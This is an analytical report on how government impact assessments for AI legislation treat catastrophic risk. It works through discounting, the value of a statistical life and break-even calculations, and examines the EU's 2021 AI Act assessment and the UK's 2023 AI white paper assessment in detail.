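# Impact Assessments for AI Legislation and Their Treatment of Catastrophic Risk

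## What an impact assessment does and how it can treat a catastrophe

An impact assessment is a document in which officials compare the expected effects of several policy options before a government adopts a rule. The European Union, the United Kingdom, California and the US federal government all require one for some rules, but only a narrower analysis, or none, for others. Since 2021, officials in all four jurisdictions have published estimates of this general kind for rules on artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the official evidence on what AI regulation costs comes from these estimates.

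Some AI rules deal with ordinary harms, such as a hiring tool that discriminates. Others deal at least partly with catastrophic harm, on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic loss or human extinction. Officials have reasonably settled methods for valuing ordinary harms, but they have no loss records for an event that has never happened. How an assessment treats such an event can decide whether a rule looks worthwhile.

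### From the problem to a net figure

Analysts begin with a problem and some evidence that markets and existing law will not fix it. They then set a baseline, which is what they expect to happen without the rule, and measure every cost and benefit as a difference from it. Under the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), the methods manual for officials who prepare EU laws, a cost or benefit counts only if it comes on top of "business as usual". For example, if the large AI developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities anyway, a law requiring those tests costs little and also achieves little. An analyst who counts the full cost of testing as a cost of the law, but also assumes that developers would have been careful without it, is using two inconsistent baselines.

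The analysts next set out the options, typically including no action, a voluntary code, and lighter and heavier versions of the rule, and estimate the costs of each. The main one is usually compliance cost, which is what a regulated organisation spends to meet a rule beyond what it would have spent anyway. The European Commission divides this into the cost of adjusting products and operations, the cost of paperwork, and charges such as fees. Enforcement costs are separate, as are indirect costs such as weaker competition or less innovation, which are much harder to estimate. A common shortcut is the unit-cost model, in which the analyst multiplies the cost per AI system or firm by the number covered. The calculation is easy to check, but the result is only as accurate as the two inputs, and it leaves out indirect costs unless the analyst adds them.

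Benefits are often harder to value than costs because they tend to emerge later and spread across society, while costs often fall on a specific group. Some benefits also have no market price, and the Commission gives fundamental rights as an example. Economists try to estimate a price by asking people what they would pay for a benefit, or by inferring it from behaviour, such as how much less a house on a noisy road sells for. A strict cost-benefit analysis would need a money value for every effect, but the Commission acknowledges that most impact assessments mix money values with physical quantities and plain description.

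Where the analysts do have money values for several years, they usually combine them into a net present value, which is benefits minus costs with later years discounted:

NPV = Σ (Bᵢ − Cᵢ) / (1 + r)ⁱ, for years i = 0 to n

B and C are the benefits and costs in year i, and r is the discount rate. A positive result means the option is worth more than it costs. In one of the Commission's examples, a project costs €10 million now and returns €2.5 million in each of the next four years. It breaks even without discounting but loses €0.71 million at a discount rate of 3 percent.

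The Commission recommends a 3 percent discount rate, after inflation, for EU policies (the 2017 edition of the toolbox had 4 percent) and asks analysts to repeat the calculation with rates at least one point higher and lower. US agencies take their rates from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced the 2023 version of the circular, which had a rate of 2 percent, with the 2003 version, which has rates of 3 and 7 percent. A loss of $1 trillion fifty years from now has a present value of about $228 billion at 3 percent and about $34 billion at 7 percent. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, a proposal for reforming US practice, Livermore (2022) warns that discounting can make preventing even an extreme harm look nearly worthless if the harm is far enough in the future. This matters less to people who expect dangerous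 AI soon. If the same loss is ten years away, its present value is $744 billion at 3 percent and $508 billion at 7 percent, and uncertainty about its probability will usually have a much larger effect on the estimate than the choice between those rates.

Officials include deaths in the calculation using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they assign to small reductions in the risk of death, expressed per death avoided. It is not a price on any particular person. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $5 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $5 million.

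This works tolerably well for seat belts and air filters but badly for extinction. Eight billion lives at $5 million each come to $40 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year, so the total cannot represent what people could pay. Livermore raises a different objection, that the total counts only the people alive at the time and leaves out all the future lives that extinction would also prevent.

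Analysts then test how much the answer depends on their assumptions. A simple method is to change one input at a time, which the European Commission calls common but possibly insufficient because inputs can interact. A fuller method is to give every uncertain input a probability distribution and run the model many times. Finally, for larger assessments, a body outside the responsible department checks the work. These bodies vary considerably in how independent they are and what they check.

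### Social, fiscal and burden estimates

The analysis described so far is a social cost-benefit analysis, which counts effects on firms, users, bystanders and government. Many official figures on AI rules come from much narrower documents. A fiscal estimate covers a bill's effect on government budgets, and a burden estimate covers the hours and money that respondents will probably spend meeting a government information requirement.

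These figures can be far apart. Suppose a rule costs society $100 million a year, mostly in testing, security work and delayed products at AI developers. The agency in charge needs twenty staff at $150,000 each, so the fiscal estimate is $3 million. Forty developers each spend 500 hours a year on reports, at $100 an hour, so the burden estimate is $2 million. All of these numbers are correct, but anyone who quotes the burden estimate as the cost of the rule understates that cost by a factor of fifty. None of the numbers measures how much harm the rule prevents.

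A rule's fiscal estimate is therefore weak evidence of its total cost or of whether it is a good idea. For example, a rule that funds a large public testing laboratory might cost the government a lot but save developers money.

### What triggers each document

The EU requires an impact assessment when an initiative is "likely to have significant economic, environmental or social impacts", in the words of an earlier edition of the European Commission's *Guidelines on Impact Assessment*. The report must cover those impacts, who will feel them and how, and Commission officials must state explicitly if they consider any impact insignificant. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's quality-control body, then gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with reservations or a negative one. A second negative opinion on a package of tobacco rules made publication before the end of 2026 unlikely,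 according to Tobacco Reporter's *EU Commission Watchdog Rejects Tobacco Impact Assessment* (2026). The Board reportedly questioned the proportionality of the measures and the lack of analysis of their tax implications.

The European Commission is revising the system. Its *Better regulation* page lists guidelines from November 2021 and a toolbox from December 2025. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), a policy paper from April, adds a "matrix of key impacts" to focus each assessment on what matters most, and extends the Board's review to more proposals. Under its rules for exceptional urgency, officials may skip the normal assessment but must publish a shorter analysis, with a cost-benefit section, within three months of the proposal. The new guidelines had not yet been published in late August, judging by the EEB's *Commission reply on Better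 Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026), a statement from a network of environmental groups.

How often officials use the exceptions matters more than how the exceptions are worded. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, cites a count by the European Parliament's research service of 80 ordinary legislative proposals since December 2024. Of these, 62 had no impact assessment, although 25 of the 62 had or would get a shorter analytical paper. The Commission has promised to do more assessments. Campaigners are unconvinced, and The Good Lobby's *The Commission’s response to our demand* (2026) argues that "urgency" is still broad enough to let officials skip an assessment whenever it suits them.

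The second gap, probably the more important one for AI, is that an EU assessment covers only the Commission's proposal, which the Parliament and the Council of member governments can change substantially before it becomes law. By the European Commission's account, the Parliament used to assess some of its own major amendments but no longer does, and the Council never has. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, has also called on both institutions to assess their amendments. The Commission wants them to use a simple cost calculation, but the EEB objects that this could ignore wider costs to society and the cost of inaction. That objection seems right for safety amendments in particular, since a method that only adds up compliance costs will count the expense of preventing a rare disaster but not the benefit.

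In the UK, the Treasury's Green Book sets out how officials should appraise a policy, and the Better Regulation Framework determines which regulations need which document. The framework applies to statutory requirements on businesses. It does not cover taxes, procurement or grants, according to the government guidance *Measures that require scrutiny by the Regulatory Policy Committee*. The OECD reports that a full assessment is required for rules with a net direct cost or saving to business of more than £10 million a year, and for rules in primary legislation. The Food Standards Agency's *Impact / De Minimis Assessments* page gave the same figure when it was last updated in February 2026. Departments must also write an early "options assessment" once regulation becomes their preferred course. Its purpose is to find the most effective, efficient and proportionate option, according to *Types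 of assessment which may be required under the Better Regulation Framework*.

The threshold is based on cost to business, not the size of the harm at stake. A regulation that costs firms £5 million a year can pass with a short assessment even if its purpose is to prevent a disaster.

The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent panel, rates the larger UK assessments as fit or not fit for purpose. In an opinion on redundancy law, the Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) explains that its rating of an options assessment rests only on the rationale for acting, the range of options and the justification for the preferred one. A green rating for such an assessment is therefore not approval of the numbers, though people sometimes read it that way. The Committee's *RPC opinion* (2026) on a national security bill adds that the rating is advisory and "does not reflect the merits of the policy itself".

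A California state agency must prepare a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment if it expects a regulation to have an economic impact of more than $50 million on Californian businesses and individuals in any twelve-month period up to a year after full implementation. The state's Department of Finance comments on the assessment. When the legislature itself writes an AI law, the bill goes through the appropriations committees, whose staff estimate what it will cost the state, but nobody has to prepare a social cost-benefit analysis.

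Federal practice has the same split between rules and bills. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. Agencies send the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump reversed that in January 2025. Bills in Congress get a budget estimate from the Congressional Budget Office instead.

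The Paperwork Reduction Act is a separate requirement with a far lower threshold. It applies when a federal agency wants to ask ten or more people or organisations the same questions, whatever the cost. The agency must publish a burden estimate, invite comments and obtain OIRA's approval. An AI reporting rule can therefore have an official cost figure even if no one has estimated its wider effects.

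None of these triggers applies when a government does nothing. Livermore thinks this is the main reason cost-benefit analysis has had so little influence on catastrophic risk in the United States. OIRA reviews what agencies bring to it and has little say over what they work on, so the decision not to act, which he regards as the most consequential one, is never analyzed. He would have OIRA lead a standing review of catastrophic risks and look for measures worth taking, building on the "prompt letters" it used to nudge agencies under George W. Bush. He thinks flaws in the method matter less than this. That is plausible when nobody has proposed a rule, but once someone has, the method can reverse the result.

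### Four treatments of the same catastrophe

Return to the invented rule that costs $100 million a year. Suppose it also cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.02 percentage points, from 0.10 to 0.08 percent. The expected loss avoided is the fall in probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

Expected loss avoided = (p₀ − p₁) × L = 0.0002 × $1 trillion = $200 million a year

A break-even analysis runs the calculation backwards. It gives the reduction in risk at which the benefits of the rule would equal its costs:

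Break-even reduction = C / L = $100 million / $1 trillion = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points a year

An assessment of this rule can treat the catastrophe in four ways. The table assumes that the rule has no other benefits.

| Treatment | What the document contains about the catastrophe | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Nothing | −$100 million |
| Named | A mention of the risk, without a figure | −$100 million |
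| Bounded | A limit or a break-even figure, here 0.01 percentage points | Positive if the rule cuts the risk by more than that |
| Valued | An expected benefit of $200 million | +$100 million |

Both versions assume the same rule, firms and risk. Over ten years, with a 3 percent discount rate and costs and benefits arriving at the end of each year, the net present value is about +$853 million in the valued version and about −$853 million in the omitted version.

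Naming the risk without quantifying it is better than omitting it, because a careful reader at least learns that the total is incomplete. But the total is the same either way, and a minister or journalist who looks only at that figure will see a rule that loses money. Omission is fine when a rule has no bearing on catastrophic risk.

Bounding does not require an estimate of how well the rule works. It gives readers a threshold, here a cut of 1 in 10,000 (0.01 percentage points) in the yearly chance of the catastrophe, and they can judge whether the rule plausibly meets it. To do so, they also need to know the baseline risk. If the yearly chance is 0.10 percent, the rule must remove a tenth of it to break even. If the chance is only 0.005 percent, no rule at this price can break even, because even removing all of the risk would fall short of the threshold. Two people who accept the same break-even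 figure can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the rule if they disagree about the baseline risk.

To value the catastrophe, analysts have to defend both the 0.02-point reduction and the $1 trillion loss, neither of which comes from a record of past events. If the true reduction could be anything from 0.002 points to the full 0.10, which would remove the risk entirely, the expected benefit ranges from $20 million to $1 billion a year. A single figure of $200 million would then give what the European Commission calls "a spurious impression of accuracy". The formula also assumes a particular attitude to risk. It treats a certain loss of $200 million as exactly as bad as a 1-in-5,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, but most people who buy insurance do not see such losses as equally bad.

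The timing of costs and benefits can matter as well. Suppose developers pay for the rule in years one to ten but the protection arrives only in years eleven to twenty, perhaps because it depends on research that takes a decade. The net present value is then about $416 million at a 3 percent discount rate but only $12 million at 7 percent, and it turns negative at rates slightly above 7 percent.

The hardest case is a loss with no obvious upper limit. If L is $1,000 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the break-even reduction falls to 1 in 10 million a year, and with a large enough L almost any rule passes if someone claims it helps a little. But if the rule increases the risk even slightly, for instance by moving development to less careful companies, the expected cost is also enormous. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the rule raises or lowers the risk, which neither formula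 can determine.

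## The European Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a single law on AI for the whole EU, and published a staff assessment alongside it. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compares five ways of regulating AI in roughly 90 pages plus annexes. Preparation took about two years. A group of 52 experts wrote ethics guidelines, more than 350 organisations tried out an accompanying checklist, and more than 1,200 respondents commented on a 2020 White Paper setting out the Commission's first ideas.

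From the start, the Commission left liability for damage caused by AI and updates to existing product safety laws to separate proposals. It also excluded AI for purely military purposes from the scope, but kept products with both military and civilian uses.

The Commission identified six problems. AI could endanger people's safety and violate their fundamental rights. Authorities lacked the powers and expertise to check whether AI systems complied with existing law. Businesses were unsure what the law required, the public mistrusted the technology, and national governments were starting to write diverging rules. The safety examples are on the scale of ordinary accidents: a medical imaging device that misdiagnoses patients unlike those in its training data, a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar road situation, or someone putting stickers on a stop sign so that cars misread it. EU safety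 law covered software built into some products but left out most stand-alone software and services such as AI-run transport.

For the baseline, officials assumed that the EU would finish revising its machinery and product safety laws, adopt new rules for online platforms and encourage voluntary AI codes. They expected safety risks and breaches of rights to grow as AI spread. They also cited forecasts that the EU market for AI would be worth between €32 billion and €66 billion in 2025, but thought these might be too high because a public backlash could limit sales. They gave the example of facial recognition, a market that a forecaster predicted in March 2020 would grow by 14.5 percent a year. By June, IBM had left that market, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to the police.

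With this baseline, regulation has an economic benefit as well as a protective one, because people may use AI more if they trust the rules. This is plausible, but most of the evidence for it came from surveys. In one, 65 percent of European companies called a lack of public trust an obstacle to adopting AI, and 69 percent named a "need for new laws or regulation", which could mean that they wanted new rules or that they feared them.

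### The five options

| Option | Who has to comply | How authorities enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Developers who sign up | Self-assessment, a check by a national authority, penalties for false claims |
| 2. Sector rules | Developers and users of particular risky applications | Differs by sector |
| 3. Mandatory rules for high-risk systems | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Checks before sale, an EU register, market surveillance afterwards |
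| 3+. The same plus codes of conduct | As option 3, plus developers of other systems who adopt a code | As option 3; breaking a code counts as an unfair commercial practice |
| 4. Mandatory rules for all AI | All developers and users | As option 3, whatever the risk |

The options share five core requirements, which officials derived from the expert group's guidelines. Developers would have to use suitable training data, keep documentation, give users adequate information, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure. Options 2 to 4 would also ban a few practices, including AI that manipulates people in ways likely to harm them, general "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities, and certain uses of facial recognition and similar technology in public places.

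Officials thought a voluntary label would raise trust somewhat, but companies that did not join could carry on as before. Sector rules could fit each use more closely, but different laws might define AI differently, and a system covered by several laws could face inconsistent duties. The Commission preferred option 3+, which, according to its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), offered proportionate safeguards while keeping costs to a minimum. Industry and public authorities agreed with limiting mandatory rules to high-risk systems, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to object.

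The Commission classified systems as high-risk mainly by what people would use them for, and an annex gives its reasons for each use. Software that screens job applicants is listed because its use was growing, a bad decision could severely damage someone's career, workers have little power against employers, existing remedies were weak, and there was already some indication of harm, including court cases. Credit scoring, exam marking, welfare decisions, predictive policing and tools that assist judges are listed for similar reasons.

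This method is sensible for selecting among existing uses but poor at finding dangers that have not yet produced a court case. The officials did not rely on past harm alone, however. They included tools for judges partly because of "increased possibilities" for their use. The five options differ in how many uses they regulate and how strictly, and none classifies a system by its capabilities or the computing power used to train it.

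### The cost of one system

The cost figures come from a unit-cost model. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, provided the underlying work under contract to the Commission. The team came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. They started from working time. For each of the five requirements they estimated how long the necessary tasks would take, and they turned the hours into money with the Standard Cost Model, a method that governments often use for paperwork:

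Cost of a requirement = hours of work × hourly labour cost

The assessment adds up the costs of the five requirements for one AI product and compares the total with the value of a typical "AI unit". It then projects the total to the whole market, first without subtracting the cost of work that firms would do anyway, and then for high-risk systems only. It estimates the cost of checks before sale separately.

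The figure of 17 percent belongs to the early part of this calculation. The reference system has a price of about €170,000, and a developer that starts from nothing would spend about €29,000 to meet all five requirements:

€29,000 / €170,000 ≈ 17 percent

This is the gross cost for a developer that keeps no proper documentation, does not check its training data and never tests for accuracy. Few serious companies are in that position, and officials described the requirements as "already state-of-the-art for many diligent business operators". The Commission's own figures are much lower because compliance cost, as defined earlier, covers only the spending that the rule adds.

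Those lower figures appear in tables attached to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). The tables come from the final draft that the Board saw. Applied to the reference system, the figures give the following results.

| Cost | Per system | Share of €170,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements, one-off | €6,000–7,000 | 3.5–4.1% |
| Verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 | 1.8–4.4% |
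| Meeting the requirements, recurrent | €5,000–8,000 | 2.9–4.7% |

The one-off costs and verification together come to between €9,000 and €14,500, about 5 to 9 percent of the price. British officials later reused these unit costs in their own assessment.

If the recurrent cost applies every year, it comes to €25,000 to €40,000 over five years of use, before discounting, which is well above the one-off cost. Adding the one-off cost brings the total to €34,000 to €54,500, or 20 to 32 percent of the system's original price. The lifetime cost of the rules could therefore exceed the "17 percent" figure, and the "4 percent" figure is not a typical lifetime cost. However, a developer and its customers may share the cost, and a business would compare it with five years of income from the system, not only with the purchase price.

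The gap between €29,000 and €6,000–7,000 is also very large. If it comes entirely from work firms would do anyway, a net cost of €6,500 would fit a market in which 78 percent of firms already did everything and 22 percent did nothing, or one in which every firm already did 78 percent of the work. The average is the same in both markets, but the rule's effects differ greatly. In the first, a minority of careless developers pay nearly the full 17 percent, and most of the safety benefit comes from them. In the second, all developers pay a little and each improves a little.

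The cost of verification depends on who does the checking. Under option 3, an outside body would check AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, while developers of most other high-risk systems would rely on internal checks. Renda and colleagues costed two forms of outside assessment. In an EU-type examination, the outside body examines the design of a particular product. Under full quality assurance, it audits the company's quality management system. The Commission's tables put such an audit at €1,000 to €2,000 per day and its renewal at €300 per hour, but they do not specify the number of days or hours, so the total cost cannot be calculated from them.

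The Commission was particularly concerned about small companies because the costs are largely fixed, so they take up a larger share of a cheaper product's price. The same €9,000 to €14,500 would be 18 to 29 percent of the price of a €50,000 system. The Commission planned to help small firms with advice and with regulatory sandboxes, where they could test products under supervision. It would not exempt them, reasoning that a small software company can affect millions of people.

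### From one system to €500 million

The headline estimate is that compliance would cost between €100 million and €500 million in total by 2025. The Commission's summary equates this with up to 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI, and assumes that between 5 and 15 percent of all AI applications are high-risk. These figures fit reasonably well with the market forecasts in the baseline:

Low: €32 billion × 5% × 5% = €80 million

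High: €66 billion × 15% × 5% = €495 million

The calculation treats the size of the market as the amount invested, and the Commission may have reached its range another way. But it shows which assumptions matter. The total varies by a factor of three depending on the assumed share of high-risk systems, and by a factor of two depending on the assumed size of the market. Neither assumption has much to do with the Act's requirements. Estimating the high-risk share also required predicting how lawyers and regulators would interpret a list that politicians had not yet negotiated.

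The total excludes the cost of verification, which the European Commission estimated at "another 2-5%" of investment in high-risk AI. Based on the same market figures, verification would add between €32 million and €495 million, bringing direct costs at the high end close to €1 billion. National authorities would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff each and the EU another five, for a total of 32 to 680 people across the EU and its 27 member states. The tables do not list salary costs for these staff.

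Using the gross figure of 17 percent makes an even larger difference, raising the high case for high-risk systems to about €1.7 billion. Applying 17 percent to the whole €66 billion market, including all the systems that the rules do not regulate, gives €11 billion. A later dispute over an industry group's estimate of €31 billion centred on the same choices.

The officials also leave the tables' rows for indirect costs empty, except for quality audits, so €500 million is only part of what the proposal could cost society.

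### The Board's two opinions

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board received the first draft on 18 November 2020 and discussed it on 16 December. The Board gave a negative opinion, so the department in charge had to revise and resubmit the draft.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion lists three significant shortcomings. The draft assessment did not explain how the Act would interact with the planned liability rules. It presented the options mostly as legal forms, such as a label or a regulation, without setting out what each would require. It was also unclear about the costs for the systems the Act would cover and whether those costs would keep small firms out of the market.

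In its detailed comments, the Board also wanted a firm justification for the four practices that the Commission planned to ban, and a clear basis for the list of high-risk systems. It asked how a list that officials could change would give businesses legal certainty. It wanted the Commission to consider whether developers would move some high-risk work outside Europe, and to learn from the United States, China and South Korea. It asked what success would look like and how to measure it.

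The draft blamed many of the problems on the complexity and unpredictability of AI systems, so the Board asked how officials could reliably identify high risks in advance. This question touches on a basic difficulty in regulating advanced AI. Sorting systems by use partly answers it, because officials can know what a hiring tool is for even when they do not know how it works internally. It does not help with a system whose dangerous uses emerge only after release.

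The department resubmitted the draft on 23 February 2021, and the Board gave a positive opinion without another meeting. It noted "substantial changes and significant improvements", particularly in the content of the options and the links with other initiatives. The published assessment describes each option in detail and gives reasons for rejecting several alternatives. For example, officials considered banning the micro-targeting of voters and consumers but left it to existing law and the proposed rules for online platforms. They also explain the order of the work, with safety requirements first and liability rules to follow.

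The Board found that the second draft still did not clearly justify its cost levels or give their sources. It asked for a detailed discussion of where and why the costs differed from those in the consultants' supporting study. The Board's positive opinion allowed the proposal to go ahead, but it did not certify the cost estimate of €6,000 to €7,000.

The Board noted the tables but did not object in either opinion to the lack of figures for benefits. It also did not ask about very large or irreversible harms. Its scrutiny improved the description of the options, and it questioned the costs to some extent, but it barely examined how much harm the Act would prevent.

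### Benefits without figures

The assessment's table lists four benefits. Officials labelled both the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights and the increase in beneficial applications "not quantifiable", meaning that a calculation was impossible. They gave the economic value of avoiding breaches of fundamental rights as an example. They labelled both higher trust and legal certainty and a higher uptake of AI "not directly quantifiable", meaning that someone could in theory do the calculation with much more data or many assumptions.

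This is fair for fundamental rights but not for safety. Officials put the two in a single entry and called both unquantifiable, although they could have applied the value of a statistical life to deaths from vehicles and medical devices, two of the Commission's own examples of products containing AI. Data on accidents involving AI were limited in 2021, so any estimate would have been rough, but officials could at least have given a break-even figure. At €5 million per death, avoiding 100 deaths would cover the €500 million at the top of the range.

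The European Commission assessed the other benefits qualitatively, describing how each option would affect the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Workers would gain from rules on hiring and monitoring software. Defendants would find it easier to challenge evidence produced with AI. Children would benefit from rules on high-risk systems that affected them under option 3, and also from rules on ordinary AI toys under option 4. Businesses and scientists would lose some freedom, a negligible amount under the voluntary label and more under the mandatory options. The summary concludes that the preferred option would "significantly mitigate risks to fundamental rights", but gives no estimate of how many breaches it would prevent.

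Most of the numbers in the discussion of risks measure opinion. In the consultation on the White Paper, 83 percent of respondents considered the possibility that AI may endanger safety important or very important, and 89 percent said the same of discriminatory outcomes. These answers are evidence of public concern, which matters for trust, but they cannot be used to estimate how often AI systems injure people or what share of the injuries better documentation would prevent.

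Officials cited an estimate by the European Parliament's research service that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. They included it in the discussion of mistrust but not in the table of benefits. They were probably right to leave it out of the table, because the estimate was for a different framework from any of the five options. If they had set it against a cost of €500 million, every option would have looked excellent and the comparison would have been useless.

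The assessment put no values on benefits, so it could not give a net present value for any option, and the choice of option 3+ rests on judgement. This matters for the comparison with option 4, which would set rules for all AI. If 5 to 15 percent of applications are high-risk, and every application costs the same to bring into compliance, option 4 would cost roughly 7 to 20 times as much as 3+. Officials argued that the extra restrictions were "not genuinely needed" and would keep society from benefiting from low-risk AI. This seems obviously correct for a spam filter or a film recommendation system, but the argument assumes that the high-risk list covers nearly all of the serious harm, and nobody estimated how much harm would remain outside it.

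### Catastrophic harm

Catastrophic harm does not appear among the six problems, in the objectives, in the Commission's summary or in the table of benefits, and it does not count for or against any option. The assessment's treatment of catastrophic risk therefore falls into the category this report calls "omitted".

Several passages come close enough to discussing catastrophic risk that a reader might classify the document differently. Near the beginning, Commission officials warn that a developer or operator could use AI to deceive people or "altogether disable human agency, control and intermediation". This passage is about people deliberately using AI against others, although the quotation alone resembles a warning about losing control of AI. The consequences the officials identify are for fundamental rights and human safety in general. They return to the subject when discussing manipulation,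 with examples such as toys and digital assistants that influence children.

The annex on high-risk uses also lists "systemic risks to rule of law, freedom and democracy" under predictive policing and related systems, and a similar risk under tools for judges. Officials use "systemic" to mean the serious but gradual damage that biased or opaque decisions can do to a legal system. Another entry, on access to basic utilities, rates irreversible harm as very likely. A long failure of power or water across a region could kill many people, so this entry is probably the closest the list comes to a catastrophe. Officials used the irreversible harm as a reason to regulate the application but did not describe how bad the worst case might be.

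In their review of risks, Renda and colleagues list protection against "sustained impairment of the living standards of future generations" among the rights that AI might affect, next to sustainability and consumer protection. That summary does not connect it to extinction or to a permanent loss of human control.

The Commission explains that an industrial robot designed to maximise the work rate in a workshop could damage property or hurt people if its designers had not properly specified what it may do. Researchers who worry about much more capable systems often describe the same mechanism, in which a machine pursues the goal it was given and causes harm that its designers failed to rule out. The Commission cites a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig for this group of risks. It did not extend the example to more capable systems, although that argument was available in Russell's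 2019 book about keeping control of advanced AI.

There is a good defence for omitting catastrophic risk from the assessment. The 2021 proposal dealt with particular uses, such as hiring, credit, exam marking, policing and safety components in products, and most of them could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, so a discussion of human extinction would have been out of place. The Board reviewed the first draft almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, and the proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which are the focus of most current arguments about catastrophic risk. Officials knew that advanced models had billions of parameters, but they cited this as a reason why European companies needed a large single market.

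The defence is weaker in two places. First, officials chose a broad definition of AI to make it "future proof" and called AI a general-purpose technology, so they could have briefly discussed whether the risks might also grow beyond the listed uses. Second, when they described how the problem would evolve, they predicted that AI would spread to more sectors and that the same harms would affect a larger share of people's lives, but they did not consider systems that become much more capable.

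The other weak point is the exclusion of low-risk systems. Option 3+ would have imposed few mandatory requirements on a general model with no declared high-risk purpose. Option 4 would have covered such a model, but its requirements on data, documentation and accuracy were not designed to detect dangerous capabilities. Concern about catastrophic risk would therefore have given an official little reason to prefer any of the five options. None was aimed at the most capable models, and hardly any government was considering such an option in early 2021.

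Omitting catastrophic risk is mostly defensible in an assessment of the law that the Commission proposed. It is much harder to defend for the law that the EU adopted in 2024, which includes duties for general-purpose models that were not among the five options. The estimate of €100 million to €500 million does not cover those duties, and the table of benefits does not list the harms they are meant to prevent.

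## The UK's 2023 assessment of its AI white paper

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper (a formal statement of policy) on regulating AI. It proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines, banking and data protection, should supervise AI in their own fields under a common set of principles. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) alongside the white paper. Unlike the European Commission's assessment two years earlier, DSIT's assessment gives a net present value for every option. It also warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the warning does not affect any of those values.

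DSIT wrote the assessment for a consultation and planned a fuller one before final decisions. Much of the modelling came from *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study the government commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. In the study's annexes, Frontier Economics dates the main report to May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT.

### Three options with negative values

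Officials compared three options with a baseline in which the UK changed nothing and the EU passed the AI Act as drafted in April 2021. Under option 1, the government would publish principles, such as fairness and transparency, that regulators could choose to follow. Option 2 would add a legal duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles, along with a central team to monitor risks, look ahead for new ones and coordinate the regulators. Neither option would place new legal duties on businesses. Option 3 would create an AI regulator to enforce rules copied from the draft AI Act, with fines of up to 6 percent of a company's global revenue.

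DSIT's totals cover ten years and are in 2019 prices, discounted at 3.5 percent. Some columns differ from their totals by £0.1 million because of rounding.

| £ million over ten years | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses read the rules | 2.7 | 5.2 | 33.7 |
| Businesses comply | 107.4 | 201.9 | 6,664.0 |
| Businesses lose profit on withdrawn AI | 48.4 | 48.4 | 483.7 |
| Cost of regulators | 45.0 | 131.6 | 385.3 |
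| Benefit from extra demand for AI | 35.9 | 35.9 | 56.7 |
| Net present value | −167.6 | −351.1 | −7,510.1 |

Doing nothing has a value of zero by definition, so on these figures it ranks above every other option. The government could still prefer option 2 because DSIT did not estimate the monetary value of reduced harm, clearer rules or better-informed consumers. DSIT rated these benefits low, medium or high, then compared the options against three policy aims: economic growth, public trust and the UK's standing as a leader in AI.

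This is a legitimate way to choose, but it implies judgements about money. To prefer option 2 to doing nothing, a minister has to believe that its unpriced benefits are worth at least £351.1 million over ten years, or about £5 for each person in the country. To prefer it to option 1, the minister has to believe that the duty and the central team are worth at least £183.5 million more than voluntary principles. Both beliefs seem reasonable. To reject option 3, the minister has to believe that its extra benefits are worth less than roughly £7.2 billion, which is much harder to assess using the words "medium" and "high".

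### How the costs add up

DSIT divides the affected firms into "AI businesses", which develop and sell AI, and adopters, which have adopted at least one AI technology. There were 3,269 AI businesses in 2022, and DSIT projects 3,388 for 2023. There were 431,671 adopters in 2020, and it projects about 573,000 for 2023. It assumes that a small AI business has two AI systems, a medium one five and a large one ten, while adopters have between one and three.

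Under option 3, a high-risk system costs about £37,000 to bring into compliance. A system that deals directly with people but is not high-risk costs about £3,300, and other systems cost nothing. The first category makes up 8.1 percent of the total and the second 39 percent, so the average cost per system is:

8.1% × £36,981 + 39% × £3,305 ≈ £4,300

DSIT applies these costs to every AI business and, at half the rate, to the 40 percent of adopters that build AI in-house. This gives 2023 costs of £48.8 million for AI businesses and £512.8 million for adopters.

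More than 90 percent of the compliance cost therefore falls on firms such as retailers with a data science team. This cost comes from very large numbers of ordinary systems, and it is almost no use for estimating the cost of regulating the few companies that build the most capable models.

The £37,000 figure comes from Renda and colleagues' study for the European Commission, converted into pounds using British wages. At DSIT's exchange rate it is about €42,000, roughly three to five times the Commission's own figure of €9,000 to €14,500 for one-off compliance and verification. The £37,000 figure looks closer to the gross cost for a developer starting from nothing, and DSIT's worked example deducts nothing for work that firms already do.

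The ten-year compliance total is also about twelve times the 2023 figure, even after discounting. This implies that the model applies the full cost to every system every year. Some of the work recurs, but the Commission put the recurrent cost at only €5,000 to €8,000. DSIT may well have overstated the compliance cost of option 3 by a factor of two or more, although option 3 would still be by far the most expensive.

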